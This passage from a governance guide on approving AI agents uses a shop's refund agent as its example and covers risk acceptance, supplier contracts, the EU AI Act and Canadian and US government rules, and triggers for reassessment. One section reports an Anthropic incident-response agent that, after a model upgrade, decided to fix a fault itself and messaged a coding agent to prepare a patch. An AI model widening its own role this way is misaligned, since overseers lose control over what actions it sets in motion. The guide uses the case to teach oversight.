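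> The finance director has approved the deployment for the pilot, on the condition that it gets no live credentials until the payment system rejects a second refund for the same item. The largest known remaining losses are $500 a day in wrong refunds and one customer's data per mistaken email. The front-line worker objects that 60 reviews a day are too many. This approval lapses on 30 June 2027.

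### Who can accept the risk

Clinton describes accepting risk as a decision for people with the authority to make it. At the shop, that should be someone whose budget would bear the loss, such as the finance director.

The process owner, who sponsors the project, shouldn't decide alone, because they will get the credit if the agent works and may be slow to give up on it if it doesn't. The security specialist may be too quick to reject it, because they would get the blame for a leak but little credit for the savings. Both should advise, and the record should include their objections.

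A senior person with no stake in the project may approve the deployment without examining it, so the finance director should attend the second session and say aloud what the largest loss would be and who would suffer it. Approval does not make an unlawful use lawful, and nobody at the shop can accept the risk of a leaked address on the customer's behalf. The legal specialist should therefore say which risks the finance director has no authority to accept.

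In one of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore divides these roles for an agent that drafts reports. The owner of the use case is accountable for whether the use is appropriate, a technology risk team advises on controls, another team builds and monitors the agent, and subject specialists approve each text. The case study doesn't specify who accepts the residual risk, and that responsibility is easy to overlook when everyone already has a role.

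The agent also needs an owner after approval. The Government of Canada advises departments to name a delegate to cover the owner's absences and to pause an agent when its ownership is unclear. If an owner leaves, the department should reassign, pause or deactivate the agent. Otherwise, it could keep running with valid credentials while its alarms go to a closed mailbox.

### What the company can ask of its suppliers

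Suppose the shop rents its agent from a software company, which uses a model from an AI developer. A customer whose refund goes to a stranger will complain to the shop, and IMDA holds that organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy. OpenAI agrees, though as a supplier it benefits from that view. Its guide suggests roughly this division of work:

| Party | Responsible for |
|---|---|
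| The shop | Who may use the agent, which data and actions it can reach, and when a person must agree |
| The agent's supplier | The security of its service, the separation of its customers' data, and any credentials it stores |
| The model's developer | Running the model and handling the text it receives |

If the shop ran the agent on its own servers, it would take over most of the supplier's work too.

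IMDA recommends contract terms on security, performance and data protection. It also suggests asking suppliers how they handle data, and whether they offer a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. The shop should add a few terms of its own:

- at least 30 days' notice before the supplier changes the model or a tool, with the old version available in the meantime;
- notice of any security incident within a day;
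- a written promise about which data the supplier can restore, and how quickly;
- a clear statement of who pays when the agent makes a mistake.

The shop's contract with its supplier may limit compensation to one year's fees, or about $10,000 at $0.20 a request. That would cover 20 days of wrong refunds at $500 a day, but possibly not the cost of a serious data leak.

A small shop may have no power to negotiate. In that case, IMDA advises considering another product or narrowing the agent's job, for example by restricting its access to sensitive data. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, confines agents that come with purchased software to that software by default. At the shop, an agent built into the ticket system could sort tickets without access to the payment system.

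### What the law requires in December 2026

Most of the guidance behind this method is voluntary, including IMDA's framework, the six cyber agencies' advice and everything the AI companies published. The EU's AI Act is law, and some governments have binding rules for their own departments.

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots. Guidance from before the amendment may still give August 2026 as the start date, as IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* does.

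That article remains useful for its warning that many companies dismiss their own duties as "the vendor's job". European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what a company that uses a high-risk system must do:

- follow the supplier's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
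- monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk as the Act defines it, and report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work;
- for Annex III systems, tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

Refunds, support tickets, invoice matching and meeting schedules are not among the high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* says most AI systems pose limited or no risk. But the shop could move into high-risk use without buying anything new, for example by asking the same agent to rank job applicants or having an AI system judge how well its refund reviewers work. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes that a company using a system can also take on a provider's much heavier duties. One way this happens is when the company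 gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Under the amendment, the original supplier must then help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The shop should look for such a clause before it tries new uses.

High-risk systems already in use before the start date come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This gives companies a reason to deploy early and then avoid improvements. Suppliers also have few official standards to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, is finished and the rest are still in development.

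Two lighter duties could affect the refund agent if the shop operates in the EU. The first requires the shop to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, and replaces a stricter duty to ensure that understanding. The second requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. It is one of the Act's transparency duties, which generally apply from 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Consumer and data protection law also apply.

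The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before putting an automated decision system into production, publish the results, and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. The *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside review for systems at every level except the lowest.

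The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as any decision that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests, and its scope includes systems that only support such decisions. A department whose agent recommends passport fee refunds would therefore probably need the assessment, but a shop using an agent to refund lamps would not.

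The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight. The memorandum does not bind private companies.

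### An agent that changed when only its model did

Clinton's account of Anthropic's incident-response agent shows how an approval can become outdated even if nobody touches the agent's permissions.

When a production system failed at night, the engineer on call had to open a chat channel, bring in the right people and document everything. Anthropic gave most of this work to an agent with three tools. It could read production logs, which contained no personal data, run the response in the chat system Slack, and draft a document for the review afterwards. Clinton's team asked its four questions:

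| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Untrusted content | None. It read only Anthropic's own logs and chat, so an attacker would need an insider or a compromised account |
| Actions | It could read widely but write only new documents and chat messages, with no edits, deletions, permission changes or outside connections |
| Blast radius | Mildly sensitive log lines in a restricted channel |
| Observability | Every action reached the security team's monitoring system |

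Anthropic was comfortable with those answers. In November 2025 it replaced the underlying model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5, without changing the tools, permissions or instructions. Soon afterwards, the agent found the cause of an incident in an error record before the responsible person arrived. Clinton quotes its reasoning: "The human is not here. What if I fixed the problem?" It sent a Slack message to another agent that could write code, and that agent prepared a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it reached production. Anthropic has since made such exchanges a regular part of its incident response, with people monitoring them.

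With the old model, the agent found faults but did not try to repair them. This behavior was not a safeguard, because the agent already had permission to send messages and a coding agent could act on them. The group should therefore ask what a much more capable agent could do with each permission.

The original answer about actions also looks too narrow, because it treated a chat message as harmless when a message to a coding agent is effectively a work order. The fix had to pass a review before it reached production, but that review was a control on code changes, not on the incident-response agent. The refund agent has a similar permission to add internal notes to orders. If the warehouse later introduces an agent that reads those notes and ships replacements, a note saying "customer needs a new lamp" could cause a shipment.

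The answer about untrusted content is also questionable, because logs often record what outsiders type, such as a search term or a web address, and Clinton doesn't say whether Anthropic removes such text.

This is one incident, reported by the company that makes and sells the model, and the account favors the newer version. It is good evidence that a model upgrade can change what an agent does with permissions it already had, but not of how often that happens.

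### Changes that call for a new assessment

OpenAI calls for a new review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment. The Government of Canada adds changes in permissions, scope and law, and IMDA adds model updates, worse performance and changes in the business. The shop should also list volume, which none of the three lists separately.

| Change | Example at the shop | What to assess again |
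|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier switches to a new version | Accuracy, likely failures and how many the reviewer catches |
| Tools | The email tool gains a field for attachments | The action list and the tests of forbidden actions |
| Data | The agent may read a customer's past orders | The worst possible leak |
| Volume | Requests rise from 200 to 600 a day | Caps, review hours and the plan for manual work |
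| Autonomy | The limit for acting alone rises from $25 to $100 | Blast radius and stop criteria |
| Connected agents | A courier's agent starts answering the refund agent's questions | Every route from a message to an effect |

An increase in requests can undermine an approval even if the agent doesn't change. At 600 requests a day, reviewing 30% of them would take 12 hours instead of four. If the shop granted every request, it would pay out an average of $4,500 an hour, which is over the $3,000 cap. Somebody would soon ask the engineer to raise the cap. That might take only a minute, but it would raise the possible loss above what the finance director accepted.

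A new model leaves the caps in place, so the group doesn't have to recalculate the money at risk. But the old test results no longer describe the agent. IMDA suggests a full governance review for model updates and a lighter one for small changes to instructions. At the shop, the agent would return to drafting until it passed the 900-case test again, which would cost $3,600. Testing four new models a year would cost $14,400, against yearly savings of about $100,000. Skipping some versions would be cheaper, if the contract allows it.

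A link to another company's agent needs particular care because, as Reid and colleagues explain, no single organisation can control the whole system once agents from several organisations interact. The shop can't inspect or pause the courier's agent, so it needs a way to cut the connection.

Several small changes can also add up to a different agent, even if none of them seems worth a meeting. An approval should therefore expire on a fixed date. Six months is a reasonable period for the refund agent, though no published source sets one.

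### The cost of a slow review

Clinton blames most secret use of AI tools on slow official routes. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools. Neither gives figures, but a support employee with 80 tickets to answer can paste them into a free chatbot in a minute, leaving the shop with no contract, logs or caps for that work.

Delay also has a direct cost. If the agent would save $400 a working day, a six-week wait for approval costs $12,000. The workshop takes 21 hours of staff time (seven people for three hours), which costs $630 at $30 an hour and perhaps two or three times that with a lawyer and an engineer. Most of the cost comes from waiting, so the shop should set the dates early rather than cut the discussion short.

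An organisation can reserve the full workshop for agents that need it. MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to enterprise architects, with testing where appropriate. IMDA's account doesn't include approval times or incident counts, so it is unclear how much time the system saved or whether the quick review approved agents it should have rejected.

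The quick route should depend on facts that the engineer can check, because a sponsor in a hurry will describe almost anything as low-risk. The shop could offer it to an agent that meets three conditions:

- it reads only what its user may already read;
- it takes in nothing that outsiders wrote;
- it produces only drafts that its user alone can see.

An agent that summarises staff meetings would qualify, and the engineer and the security specialist could answer within two days. Anthropic's incident-response agent would not qualify, because it posted messages that other people and agents could act on. Agents approved this way still need an owner, an expiry date and the same triggers for reassessment.

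Clinton also describes compliance staff with no engineering background who built their own agents on an internal platform, where the company could see them. Such a platform gives employees a practical alternative to secret tools, though he doesn't say how many of those tools it replaced.

The threat that people will use an agent secretly is a good reason to answer quickly, but it doesn't make a dangerous permission safer. The refund agent reads text written by outsiders and pays out money, so it needs the full workshop. While the group waits for a workshop date, the engineer can prepare to replay old tickets in the test system, where no customer is affected.
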